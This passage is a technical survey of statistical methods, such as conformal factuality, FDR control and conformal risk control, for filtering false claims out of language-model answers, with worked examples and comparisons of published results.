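When a model invents a whole biography for a name it doesn't recognise, every claim may be false. The FDP is then 1 whether the filter keeps one claim or twenty, and falls to 0 only if the filter removes them all. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that this makes it impossible to limit the FDP in every case, so a guarantee has to be about its average or about how often it is large. The filter must also remove some answers entirely. If 20 percent of a service's answers are entirely false and the target FDR is 10 percent, the filter must remove every claim from at least half of those answers, even if it makes no other mistakes.

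The pooled rate is more forgiving here, because a short fabrication hardly affects it if there are enough long, accurate answers. Benjamini and Hochberg rejected this rate, E[V]/E[R], for a different reason. If every null hypothesis is true, every discovery is false, so the ratio is 1 for any method that makes discoveries and no method can control it. That objection matters less for a service that pools thousands of answers, since some of their claims will be true.

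All the per-answer rates treat an empty answer as free of error. The convention is sensible, since withholding a fabricated biography is the right thing to do, but it also gives a perfect score to a filter that deletes everything. Benjamini and Hochberg's own formula shows how much it can hide:

FDR = P(R > 0) × E[V/R | R > 0].

Suppose a filter removes every claim from 80 percent of answers, and in the remaining 20 percent, an average of one claim in four is false. The FDR is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5 percent, but readers who receive a non-empty answer see 25 percent false claims on average. Empty answers don't affect the pooled rate, because they add nothing to the number of false claims or the total number of claims.

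Papers use "FDR" for more than one of these numbers. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that either give a whole answer or reply "I don't know". It defines the FDR as the probability that an answer is wrong given that the system gives one. If the whole answer counts as one claim, this is the pooled rate. A system that answers 20 percent of questions and gets a quarter of those wrong would have an FDR of 25 percent by this definition and 5 percent by Benjamini and Hochberg's.

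Experiments show that empty answers can have a large effect. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, filtered answers from GPT-6 Luna, which could search Wikipedia several times before answering. On questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, they set the threshold so that 95 percent of answers should contain no unsupported claim. Only 17.2 percent of answers retained any claims, and 89.1 percent of those were fully supported. Counting the empty answers as successes gives a rate of about 98 percent, so the filter appears to beat its target although the non-empty answers fall short of it.

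GPT-4o-mini, an older model, did worse in the multi-hop study. At the 95 percent target, 96.4 percent of its answers counted as fully supported, but only 9.7 percent were non-empty, and 71.7 percent of those were fully supported. Tightening the target from 85 to 95 percent lowered the supported share of retained claims from 88.6 to 82.1 percent. Both experiments had only 30 test questions per split, so at the 95 percent target these last figures rest on about three non-empty answers in each. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the problem follows from the formula.

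Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose reporting two more numbers: the share of answers that retain at least one claim, and the share of those in which every claim is correct. They count an empty answer as a failure if the reference text contained what the user needed. Developers should publish both numbers next to any per-answer guarantee. The guarantee can't cover only non-empty answers, because if every claim a model makes is false, the error rate among those answers is 100 percent no matter how the claims are filtered.

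### Which rate suits whom

An exceedance guarantee best serves someone reading a single long answer, because good and bad luck can't average out over one answer. For a short answer, this guarantee limits the chance of any false claim. An FDR limit is much less useful to this reader, who can't tell whether the service behaves like A or like C.

The operator of a service sees thousands of answers, so averages are meaningful. The pooled rate directly measures harm that grows with the number of false claims. If each user should count equally, however long their answer, the per-answer FDR is better, along with the share of empty answers. An operator can also publish a per-claim rate and a per-response rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) includes both for a set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

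The choice of rate can change which model looks better. In the older ChatGPT data, o3 had a lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7 against 12.9 percent) but a higher share of responses with a major error (22.0 against 20.6 percent), perhaps because its responses contained more claims. These differences are small and may be noise, but an operator would pick a different model depending on which rate they used.

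Medical and legal users usually need a limit on the chance of any false claim. A patient may act on one sentence about a dose, and a lawyer can be fined for one invented case, however many accurate citations surround it. Hemerik also points out that guarantees that tolerate some errors don't carry over to part of the list. If there is 90 percent confidence that at most three of 15 claims are false, three of the four claims a user cares about could still be false. When no retained claim is false, any selection from the list is also free of false claims. But with this stricter limit, long answers will lose many true claims or come back empty.

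A doctor who will check every claim against a guideline before acting on it can accept a weaker guarantee. Benjamini and Hochberg recommended the FDR for a similar case, screening chemicals as possible drugs, where false leads mainly waste the time of whoever does the follow-up tests. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the FDR in its experiments on medical question answering. That choice is reasonable if an expert will verify the answer, but not if the answer goes straight to a patient.

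## Guaranteeing that no false claim remains

If an answer goes straight to a patient, it is sensible to guarantee that, with a chosen probability such as 90 percent, every claim left in it is true. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, provides this guarantee for any language model and any score, but it sometimes leaves very little of the answer.

### An answer as a set of statements

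Conformal prediction normally produces a set of possibilities. A program that diagnoses coughs might return "cold or flu", with a 90 percent guarantee that the set includes the right diagnosis. A set of possible biographies would be endless, and nobody could read it. Mohri and Hashimoto never write such a set down. Instead, each answer y stands for the set of all statements that entail it:

E(y) = {all statements y′ such that y′ entails y}.

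The set for the answer "Marrowby was born in Europe" includes "Marrowby was born in Graz", "Marrowby was born in Trieste" and every other statement specific enough to imply a European birth. If the reference text gives Graz as the birthplace, the reference is in the set and the answer is correct. The set for "Marrowby was born in Trieste" is much smaller and doesn't include the reference, so that answer is wrong.

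An answer is therefore correct exactly when the set of statements that entail it contains the reference. Removing a claim makes the answer less specific and this set larger, much as adding a diagnosis turns "cold" into "cold or flu". An answer with no claims has the largest set, because every statement entails it. The remaining choice is how many claims to remove.

### From labelled answers to a cut-off

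For each calibration answer, the developer finds the safe threshold, the lowest one that removes every false claim. The false claims in the Marrowby biography score 0.90 (the birthplace) and 0.35 (the medal), so its safe threshold is the lowest one that removes the birthplace claim.

| Keep claims scoring above | Claims kept | False claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.35 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.84 | 3 | 1 |
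| 0.90 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 |

The safe threshold is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, which is 0.90 here, or just above that score if the filter also keeps claims that score exactly at the threshold. The medal claim and the six true claims don't affect it. If an answer has no false claims, its safe threshold is zero and the filter could keep everything.

With 99 calibration answers and a target level of 0.10, the cut-off for every new answer is the 90th smallest safe threshold. Suppose it is 0.93. If a user asks about Marrowby, the filter keeps two claims, that Marrowby was a botanist and was born in 1871. If the cut-off had been 0.88, the filter would also have kept the false birthplace, and this biography would have been one of the failures that the target allows.

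Nine of the 99 calibration answers have safe thresholds higher than the cut-off, so the cut-off depends on the false claims with the highest scores. If ten of the 99 answers contained a false claim with a score of 0.99, the cut-off would be at least 0.99, and the filter would remove even the claim about Marrowby's profession. Better scores for the other 89 answers would not bring the cut-off below 0.99.

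### Why the promise holds

The proof treats the new answer as the hundredth in the series. It also has a safe threshold, although nobody knows it yet. If this unknown value is at or below the cut-off, the cut-off is safe for the new answer and no false claim remains. If it is above the cut-off, at least one false claim gets through. So

P(no false claim remains) = P(new safe threshold ≤ 90th smallest of the other 99) = 90/100.

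The last step is the usual ranking argument for exchangeable cases.

The argument has several premises:

- The calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, and the same model, decomposer and score handle all of them. The developer fixes these before looking at the calibration labels.
- The labels are correct, for whichever meaning of "false" the developer has chosen.
- An answer with no claims counts as correct.
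- Merging the retained claims into prose neither adds nor removes a claim.
- No two safe thresholds are equal. Mohri and Hashimoto break ties by adding a little random noise to the scores.

The proof doesn't assume that claims within an answer are independent. It ranks whole answers, so it still holds if a model confuses two people and gets ten claims wrong at once.

The premise about merging can easily fail. In one published example, the filter removed the claim that polio had affected the leg of the Indian high jumper Sharad Kumar. The merged text still said that Kumar pursued sports "despite his condition", without naming any condition. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the retained claims next to the text so that readers can compare the two.

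### The results with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest. They took 50 prompts each from FActScore (biographies), Natural Questions (search queries) and MATH (mathematics problems). They labelled every claim themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They counted subjective claims as correct and unverifiable claims as false. To score the claims, they had GPT-4 answer each prompt five more times, and gave a claim a higher score the more of these answers supported it.

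Removing about half of the claims on FActScore raised the share of answers without a false claim from 30 to 80 percent. On Natural Questions, removing about a quarter raised it from 78 to 93 percent. On MATH, the share rose from 75 to 95 percent, and removing about a tenth of the steps was enough for a gain of around 15 percentage points.

A MATH answer counts as correct if every remaining step is right, even when the solution is incomplete. In one problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit i and got one of them wrong. The filter removed that step, leaving a partial solution with one term still to work out. At the 80 percent target, most biographies lost about half their claims. The biography of one Colombian high jumper, though, was reduced to a recommendation to use a search engine.

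Mohri and Hashimoto tested the guarantee by splitting each dataset in half at random 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and measuring the success rate on the other. On average, the success rates were very close to the targets. But each half had only 25 answers, and the success rate varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation is noise from testing on so few answers. The rest comes from differences between the thresholds, which matter to any developer who calibrates once and keeps the threshold, because the guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as questions. If the answers are independent draws and the target is 90 percent, the true success rate of a fixed threshold has a standard deviation of about 5 points with 25 calibration answers and 3 points with 99.

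### An average can hide a bad group

A larger calibration set doesn't help with the other average, the one over questions. Suppose 80 percent of questions are about famous people and 20 percent about obscure ones. If 95 percent of the filtered answers about famous people are free of false claims, but only 70 percent of those about obscure people are, the overall rate is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90.

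The promise of 90 percent holds, yet someone who asks about an obscure botanist faces three times the stated risk.

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, had two small models write biographies of 8,541 people and sorted these people into 77 overlapping groups by attributes such as sex. Conformal filtering hit its targets almost exactly over the whole dataset, but within groups it missed them by up to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the model, score and target. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, found larger gaps between topics. With one threshold for all topics and a target of 80 percent, answers from Google's Gemma-3 12B were free of false claims 88 percent of the time for movies but only 65 percent for artworks.

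Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each question separately. Without strong assumptions about the data, a method can achieve this only by removing so much that the output is useless. Intermediate guarantees are possible, and the simplest holds separately for each of several groups of questions that the developer defines in advance.

### Guarantees for groups

If the groups don't overlap, the developer can calibrate a separate threshold for each. With a target level of 0.10, each group needs at least nine labelled answers, and far more for a stable threshold. Overlapping groups are harder, since one person can be a woman, a scientist and an Austrian. Liu and Wu start from a common threshold, find the group whose error is worst after weighting by size, recalibrate the threshold for its members and repeat. This reduced the average error within groups for every model and score they tried,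 but didn't eliminate it.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, replace the fixed cut-off with one predicted from features of the question and answer. Let S be the safe threshold of a calibration answer and g the threshold that the prediction assigns to it. They fit the prediction by minimising the average of

loss = (1 − α)(S − g) if S ≥ g, and α(g − S) if S < g.

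With α = 0.10, the loss for a threshold that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount. The best fit therefore lies above about 90 percent of the safe thresholds. If one feature is membership in a group, the fit must also lie above about 90 percent of the safe thresholds within that group, because otherwise shifting the threshold for all its members would reduce the loss.

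To make the guarantee exact for a finite calibration set, the fit also has to include the new answer, whose safe threshold is unknown. Cherian and colleagues try out possible values for it, refit each time, and use the highest value that is still no greater than its own predicted threshold. After a small random adjustment, this gives

P(no false claim remains | the question is in group G) = 1 − α

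for every group G on the developer's list. The guarantee is still an average within each group, and it doesn't cover groups that the developer left out.

They tested this on biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, grouped by page views in January 2023. Because the scores were poor, they allowed up to three false claims per biography. With a single threshold, the success rate depended on how popular the page was. With the predicted threshold, it was close to the target for every group, because the filter kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

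### Better scores, and a probability for each question

Group guarantees do not limit how many true claims the filter removes. Cherian and colleagues address that problem by learning a better score. They take a weighted combination of four existing scores: how often a claim recurs when the model answers again, the model's stated confidence, the claim's position in the answer, and the probability the model assigns to the claim being true. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to retain as many claims as possible. Changing the weights also changes the calibrated threshold, so the optimisation accounts for how the threshold responds. The final calibration uses different answers from the ones that trained the weights, which keeps the guarantee valid.

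On a large collection of medical questions with a 90 percent target, the learned score retained 39 percent of claims on average, while the frequency score used by Mohri and Hashimoto retained 24 percent. GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled each claim by checking whether a reference answer supported it, so "false" here means unsupported by the reference. The references vary in quality, and a language model wrote some of them.

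Keeping 39 percent still removes more than half of each answer, so Cherian and colleagues also let the guaranteed probability vary between questions. The developer chooses how much of an answer to keep, for example 70 percent of its claims. A model trained on separate labelled answers then estimates the highest probability the filter can guarantee for each question while keeping that much. In one example, a user asks GPT-3.5-Turbo how often a shingles vaccine is required. A 90 percent guarantee removes almost the entire answer, while a 63 percent guarantee keeps nearly all of it. The two versions also use different scores, so the lower probability doesn't account for the whole improvement.

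The stated probabilities are calibrated. Among answers with a stated probability between 70 and 80 percent, between 70 and 80 percent contain no false claim, and this holds within each group on the list. On the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50 to 85 percent. A stated probability of 63 percent could help a doctor decide which answers to check first. But for a patient who will act on the answer, a 37 percent chance of at least one false claim is hard to accept, and the number doesn't show which claim to doubt.

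### Multiplying the scores

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same objection for medicine and law in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*. Their method, MACI, tries to retain more claims while keeping the promised probability fixed.

MACI sorts the claims from highest to lowest score and multiplies the scores one at a time, stopping before the product falls below a threshold. For the Marrowby biography, the product is 0.97 after one claim, 0.92 after two, 0.83 after three and 0.70 after four. A threshold of 0.90 would keep the first two claims. Lowering it to 0.80 would also keep the third, which gives a false birthplace.

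If the scores were exact probabilities and errors were independent, the product would be the chance that all the retained claims are true. Real scores don't meet these conditions, so MACI calibrates the threshold by ranking, as before. The lowest safe threshold for Marrowby is just above 0.83, the product at which the birthplace claim is added. The guarantee doesn't require independent errors. Noh and colleagues assume independence only when they calculate how many claims an ideal filter could retain.

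Multiplying the scores makes the filter stricter for long answers and more lenient for short ones. With a product threshold of 0.80 and an ordinary cut-off of 0.93, an answer with ten claims that each score 0.95 keeps all ten under the ordinary cut-off but only four under the product rule. An answer with two claims that each score 0.90 loses both under the ordinary cut-off but keeps both under the product rule. This makes sense because ten fairly reliable claims are more likely to include an error than two slightly less reliable ones.

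Noh and colleagues argue that the older method is fragile because one false claim's score determines each answer's safe threshold. MACI only partly avoids this problem, because the highest-scoring false claim still determines where the multiplication has to stop, although the scores of the claims above it now matter too.

The method also calibrates a separate threshold for each group of questions and takes its scores from three models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3), each of which estimates the probability that a claim is true. These models often miss different false claims, so a weighted average of their estimates is more accurate than any one of them. The weights minimise the share of false claims that get through, provided most true claims still pass.

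Noh and colleagues compared the three methods on the same answers, fixing the promised probability in each case. The table shows the share of all claims retained.

| Questions and target | Mohri and Hashimoto | Cherian and colleagues | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Medical, 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Medical, 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| Biographies, 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
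| Biographies, 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Biographies, 95% | 1% | 6% | 13% |

Overall success rates were within two percentage points of the target in every row. MACI also did well within groups. For the medical answers most at risk of false claims, it met the 80 percent target, while the single threshold reached only 73 percent. When Noh and colleagues let the promised probability vary, as Cherian and colleagues propose, the older method retained 26 percent of the claims in the biographies and left only 72 percent of the answers free of false claims, while MACI retained 28 percent of the claims and left 90 percent of the answers free of false ones.

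These gains are large, but it is hard to tell how much the multiplication contributes. MACI's scores come from three large models that judge each claim directly, whereas the method of Cherian and colleagues used scores from repeated sampling. The baseline is also surprisingly weak. Conformal factuality kept 2 percent of claims in Noh and colleagues' tests, but 24 percent in Cherian and colleagues' tests on the same collection of medical questions at the same 90 percent target. Implementation details evidently matter a lot, so the improvement over the original method may be much smaller than the table indicates. Even with MACI, a 95 percent guarantee for biographies requires removing 87 percent of the claims.

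### Adapting to the question without naming groups

Group methods need someone to define the groups and sort each new question into one. Rubashevskii and colleagues use the wording of the question instead. They train a small neural network on labelled answers to predict how much uncertainty a claim can have before false claims start to appear for that kind of question. The filter divides each claim's uncertainty by this predicted limit and keeps the claim if the result is no higher than a single calibrated cut-off. If the predicted limits for two questions are 0.2 and 0.5 and the cut-off is 1.1, the filter keeps claims with an uncertainty of up to 0.22 for the first question and 0.55 for the second.

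The experiment covered eight topics, with 300 answers each and a target success rate of 80 percent. For Mistral 7B, the average gap between a topic's success rate and the target fell from 3.60 to 0.87 percentage points, and for Gemma-3 12B it fell from 6.45 to 0.85. For artworks, Gemma's worst topic, the success rate rose from 65 to 81 percent. Calibrating each topic separately reduced the average gaps further, to 0.33 and 0.50 points, but requires knowing the topic.

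The improvements within topics were measured, but the proof covers only the average over all questions. Success rates for individual topics also varied more between random splits with the adaptive filter than with a single threshold. Both methods removed more than 80 percent of the correct claims, and the adaptive filter kept about four or five claims per answer. The adaptive filter mostly shifts removals to the topics that need them. For artworks, the share of Gemma's claims removed rose from 81 to 89 percent.

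### Choosing among whole answers

A system can generate several answers and return one that looks reliable as a whole, instead of cutting claims out of a single answer. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) sample 20 answers to each question and multiply the claim scores within each answer. They discard answers whose product falls below a threshold and pick at random from the rest. "I don't know" is always an option, with a starting weight of 0.1, and the 20 answers share the other 0.9.

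Suppose ten of the 20 answers pass, and two of those contain a false claim. The ten have a total weight of 0.45, and "I don't know" adds 0.10, so the surviving weight is 0.55. The two bad answers have a combined weight of 0.09, so the chance of returning a false claim is 0.09/0.55, or 16 percent. The chance of returning "I don't know" is 0.10/0.55, or 18 percent. Calibration repeats this calculation for many questions with labelled answers, then selects the lowest threshold at which the average risk, with a small correction for the new question, stays within the target.

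This method works best when claims build on each other, because it keeps answers whole. On mathematics problems, filtering claim by claim very often left solutions incomplete once the target reached 60 percent. When the system chose among whole answers, the solutions it returned were more often complete as the target rose. Results on biographies were mixed. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, rated the returned biographies higher than the filtered ones, but rated the filtered ones higher on average when refusals were included. The returned biographies were also slightly less likely to be entirely true. If none of the 20 answers is correct, choosing among them can't help, but a claim filter can still keep the true parts.

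### Why this is stricter than FDR control

Any limit on the chance of a false claim also limits the FDR, as *Most Powerful Test with Exact Family-Wise Error Rate Control* (2025) proves in a lemma. How much stricter the promise is depends on what the failures look like. Since answers without false claims add nothing to the FDR,

FDR = P(at least one false claim) × average FDP of the answers that have one.

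If a typical failed answer keeps ten claims and two are false, a 10 percent failure rate gives an FDR of only 2 percent. A user who needs an FDR of 10 percent could accept false claims in half of all answers, as long as failed answers still averaged two false claims in ten.

Conformal factuality does not distinguish between mild and severe failures, and both raise the cut-off for every answer. With the cut-off of 0.93, the Marrowby biography keeps two of its six true claims. A cut-off of 0.50 would keep five true claims and the false birthplace. Conformal factuality counts that as a failure, but an FDR target of 10 percent allows an FDP of 1/6 in one answer if enough other answers have no false claims.

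## Limiting the share of false claims with a calibrated threshold

To use that allowance, a developer has to calibrate the threshold against the average FDP instead of the presence of any false claim. Conformal risk control is the obvious method, since it extends conformal prediction from yes-or-no failures to any bounded measure of harm. But it requires that the measured harm never increase when the threshold gets stricter. The FDP can increase, and every fix either loses some true claims or weakens the guarantee.

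### Conformal risk control

The measure of harm is a loss, a number that says how bad a filtered answer is. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss of calibration answer i when the filter uses threshold λ, where a higher λ is stricter, and let B be the largest possible loss. With n calibration answers, the developer takes the lowest λ for which

[L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The loss of the new answer is unknown, so the calculation uses its largest possible value, B. The expected loss of the new answer is then at most α.

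If the loss is 1 when the filter keeps any false claim and 0 otherwise, this rule is conformal factuality. With 99 calibration answers and a target level of 0.10, the inequality allows nine failures, as before. The loss can also be a fraction, such as the share of an answer's false claims that the filter keeps. At a threshold of 0.50, this loss is 1/2 for the Marrowby biography, because the filter removes the false claim about the medal but keeps the one about the birthplace.

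The proof compares the developer's threshold with an ideal one, the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 answers is at most α. Finding the ideal threshold would require knowing the new answer's loss. Under exchangeability, the new answer is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at the ideal threshold is at most α. The developer uses B in place of the new answer's loss, and B is at least as large, so the developer's threshold is at least as strict as the ideal one. If a stricter threshold never increases the loss, the new answer's expected loss at the developer's threshold is also at most α.

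The last step fails for the FDP, as the Marrowby biography shows.

| Claims kept | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDP | 25% | 29% | 17% | 20% | 25% | 33% | 0% |

The false discovery proportion (FDP) goes up whenever the filter removes a true claim while a false one remains. Tightening the filter so that it keeps three claims instead of six doubles the FDP if all three removed claims are true.

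*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses a known example in which a calibrated threshold can miss its target by a wide margin. The strictest threshold is always safe. At every other threshold, each answer has a loss of 1 with probability p, independently of its loss at the other thresholds. Suppose p is 0.30, the target is 0.10 and there are 20 calibration answers. Any one bad threshold has less than a 1 percent chance of passing calibration. But with 100 bad thresholds, at least one often passes, and the expected loss is 0.16. With 1,000, it is 0.30. With 100 calibration answers, bad thresholds almost never pass and the problem disappears. Real FDPs are less erratic because neighbouring thresholds keep mostly the same claims, but a developer who tries many thresholds on few answers faces the same danger.

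### Making each loss monotone

One fix is to replace the FDP at each threshold with the highest FDP at that threshold or any stricter one. For Marrowby, this new loss is 33 percent when the filter keeps three or more claims and zero when it keeps fewer. The loss never increases as the threshold rises, so conformal risk control applies. Since the loss is never smaller than the FDP, the bound on its expected value also bounds the FDR.

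The monotone loss can be much higher than the FDP when a false claim scores well. If the highest-scoring claim in an answer is false and the other 24 are true, the unfiltered answer has an FDP of 4 percent, but its monotone loss is 100 percent at every threshold that keeps the false claim.

Prinster and colleagues point out that making the average FDP monotone is far less wasteful than making each answer's FDP monotone. Suppose one answer has an FDP of 33 percent at a threshold of 0.80 and 10 percent at 0.50, while another has the reverse. The average FDP is 21.5 percent at both thresholds. But at 0.50 the monotone loss is 33 percent for each answer, so the average monotone loss is also 33 percent, even though the average FDP is not that high at any threshold.

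### Learn Then Test

Learn Then Test, from Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, does without monotonicity. It treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis, with the null that the FDR at this threshold exceeds α. The developer tests all the candidates on the calibration answers, corrects for the number of tests, and picks the passing threshold that keeps the most claims. The guarantee is

P(FDR of the chosen threshold ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

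where the probability is over the calibration sets that could have been drawn, and δ is a failure rate such as 0.10.

A high-probability guarantee is more useful than an average one for a developer who calibrates only once. In an object detection experiment by Aldirawi and colleagues, ordinary conformal risk control had an average loss close to its target of 33 percent, but the loss exceeded the target in about 48 percent of the random splits, partly because of noise in the test sets.

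The stronger guarantee requires independent calibration answers and a safety margin. In a simple version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray, with probability at least 1 − δ all m candidate thresholds satisfy

FDR ≤ average calibration FDP + √(ln(m/δ) / 2n).

With 400 answers, 200 thresholds and δ = 0.10, the margin is 9.7 percentage points. A developer with a 10 percent target would need a threshold that lets through almost no false claims in the calibration set. With 4,000 answers, the margin falls to 3.1 points.

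*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) uses this approach to filter descriptions of images. Its best score comes from asking the model that wrote the description whether each claim is true of the image. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". On everyday photographs, this score ranked a true claim above a false one 70 to 82 percent of the time, depending on which of five models wrote the description. Scores from CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, did so 51 to 63 percent of the time.

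The filter was calibrated on 400 photographs and tested on 100. For descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, the average FDP was 5.4 percent with the model's own score and 10.2 percent with CLIP. The filter removed every claim from 25 percent of descriptions with the model's own score and from 57 percent with CLIP. These empty descriptions count as zero in the average FDP. Dividing by the share of non-empty descriptions gives the average for readers who received any text, which was about 7 percent with the model's own score and about 24 percent with CLIP. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B did better, with an average FDP of 3.6 percent and no empty descriptions. But on detailed captions of birds, cars and dogs, the filter removed every claim from 78 percent of LLaVA's descriptions, even with the better score.

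The guarantee is weaker than these results. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested each threshold at 10 percent, but after correcting for up to 20,000 candidates, they guarantee only a limit of 17.0 percent, with 90 percent confidence. With that many candidates, the full margin is 12.4 points, so they could not have certified a 10 percent limit with 400 photographs even if the filter had made no errors. The correction also assumes thresholds fixed in advance, but the candidates are the calibration scores themselves. A fixed grid of a few hundred thresholds would avoid this problem and reduce the margin.

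Their test of labelling errors fits the earlier point that marking true claims as false makes a filter stricter. When they flipped 5 percent of the calibration labels at random, the share of empty descriptions rose from 25 to 53.5 percent, and at 15 percent it reached 77 percent. The average FDP fell to nearly zero. Most high-scoring claims are true, so most random flips among them mark true claims as false. A judge that systematically accepts a popular misconception would make the filter less strict.

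### Searching from the safest threshold

Ordinary conformal risk control takes the lowest threshold that passes, even if some stricter ones fail. The generalized version by Prinster and colleagues starts at the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step, stopping before the adjusted average loss first exceeds α. If Marrowby's were the only answer and the limit on its FDP were 20 percent, the ordinary search would keep six claims. The generalized search would keep two, because keeping a third raises the FDP to 33 percent. With thousands of answers, the average changes much more gradually, so a single false claim affects the search less.

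The guarantee has an extra term:

expected loss ≤ α + Kε.

K measures how abruptly the loss can change. Moving the threshold by d must change the loss of any answer by at most K × d. The other factor, ε, is the average distance the chosen threshold moves when someone replaces one calibration answer with another. If K is 2 and ε is 0.005, the bound is one percentage point above the target.

The extra term comes from comparing the developer's threshold with the ideal one. Any fixed threshold at least as strict as the ideal one has an average loss of at most α over the n + 1 answers. But the developer's threshold shifts slightly depending on which answer is the new one. The shift averages ε, and each unit of shift adds at most K to the loss.

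Without some condition of this kind, the expected loss can exceed the target even when the search starts from a safe threshold. Prinster and colleagues construct three answers for which the search always stops at the threshold where the new answer's loss is highest, making the expected loss 1.5 times the target.

The FDP doesn't meet the smoothness condition with an ordinary threshold. Marrowby's FDP drops from 33 percent to zero as the threshold passes 0.90, however small the movement, so no finite K works. Restricting the threshold to an evenly spaced grid makes K finite, but K can then be as large as one divided by the spacing, and Kε becomes the average number of grid steps the threshold moves. If replacing one answer moves the threshold by one step a tenth of the time, the bound is 10 percentage points above the target.

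Random smoothing would help more. If the filter draws its threshold uniformly from an interval of width 0.05 above the calibrated value, the expected FDP changes continuously, with K at most 20. The bound is then one percentage point above the target if ε is 0.0005. However, the developer would have to accept that the filter may remove different claims from the same answer on different runs.

Prinster and colleagues describe smoothness of the loss as a property of the unknown environment. Their main method avoids relying on it by adjusting the model's behavior, which a developer can design to be smooth. But for claim filtering they apply the generalized search directly to the FDP, so the support for that use comes from an experiment rather than the α + Kε theorem.

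### Two other theories, and a test on medical answers

Two other papers from 2026 allow losses that aren't monotone, and one of them covers the FDP without any smoothness condition. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) separates the original proof into two parts: monotone losses make the calibration stable, and stable calibration controls the risk. Only the second part is essential. The instability, β, is how much the average loss increases when the developer judges each answer with a threshold calibrated on the other answers instead of on all of them.

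Aldirawi and colleagues instead count how many thresholds the developer tries. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a fixed grid of m thresholds, the excess over α is at most

D = √(ln(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n ln(2m))).

| Theory | Main conditions | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Prinster and colleagues | The loss is smooth and the chosen threshold is stable | α + Kε |
| Angelopoulos | Leaving out one answer barely changes the average loss | α + β |
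| Aldirawi and colleagues | Answers are independent and the grid is fixed | α + D |

The third bound is the easiest to apply to claims. It requires a threshold whose expected loss is within the target, and a threshold that removes every claim always meets this requirement. With 200 thresholds, D is 6.1 percentage points for 1,000 calibration answers and 1.9 points for 10,000. To obtain the original guarantee, a developer can subtract D from the target before calibrating. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that, for the standard selection rule, no bound that covers all such losses can shrink at a faster rate.

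For well-behaved data, the correction based on β can be much smaller. Angelopoulos tested FDR control on images of polyps, where each pixel that the model marks as part of a polyp is a discovery. With 500 calibration images, the estimate of β was 0.00007, so the correction made almost no difference. However, this estimate came from repeatedly resampling the calibration data, which has not been proven valid for this purpose. As the threshold changes, the FDP also moves in much larger jumps for an answer with ten claims than for an image with thousands of pixels, so the correction for text is probably larger.

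Prinster and colleagues tested the generalized search on the 4,851 medical questions in MedLFQA, using the same claims and labels as Cherian and colleagues. GPT-3.5-Turbo had written the answers, GPT-4o had split them into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had labelled the claims. The main scores were the model's own confidence estimates. Prinster and colleagues randomly split the questions 25 times, each time using 70 percent for calibration and 30 percent for testing, with 200 candidate thresholds and 20 target levels from 0.5 to 10 percent.

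The average FDR was at or below every target level. The generalized search kept at least as many true claims as either monotone losses or Learn Then Test, and often many more. The same pattern appeared with scores based on token probabilities and on how often a claim recurs across repeated answers.

This is good evidence that the jumps in individual FDPs matter little when there are thousands of calibration answers. For a fixed grid of 200 thresholds and about 3,400 independent answers, D is 3.2 percentage points, so even the worst-case theory would guarantee a rate of at most 13.2 percent at a 10 percent target. But at a 2 percent target, D is larger than the target, so the evidence is only empirical.

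The comparison with Learn Then Test isn't quite fair, because that method gives a guarantee for the particular calibration set and naturally keeps fewer claims. FDR and recall also don't measure how many answers were empty. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled claims from its own answers, so the labels may repeat its mistakes.

### Requiring a fraction of the claims to be true

A developer can avoid the smoothness problem by controlling how often the FDP is too high instead of its average. The guarantee is then

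P(at least a fraction a of the retained claims is true) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is now the share of answers that may fail. Statisticians had studied this kind of exceedance control for decades, and Mohri and Hashimoto brought it to claim filtering along with conformal factuality, which is the case a = 1.

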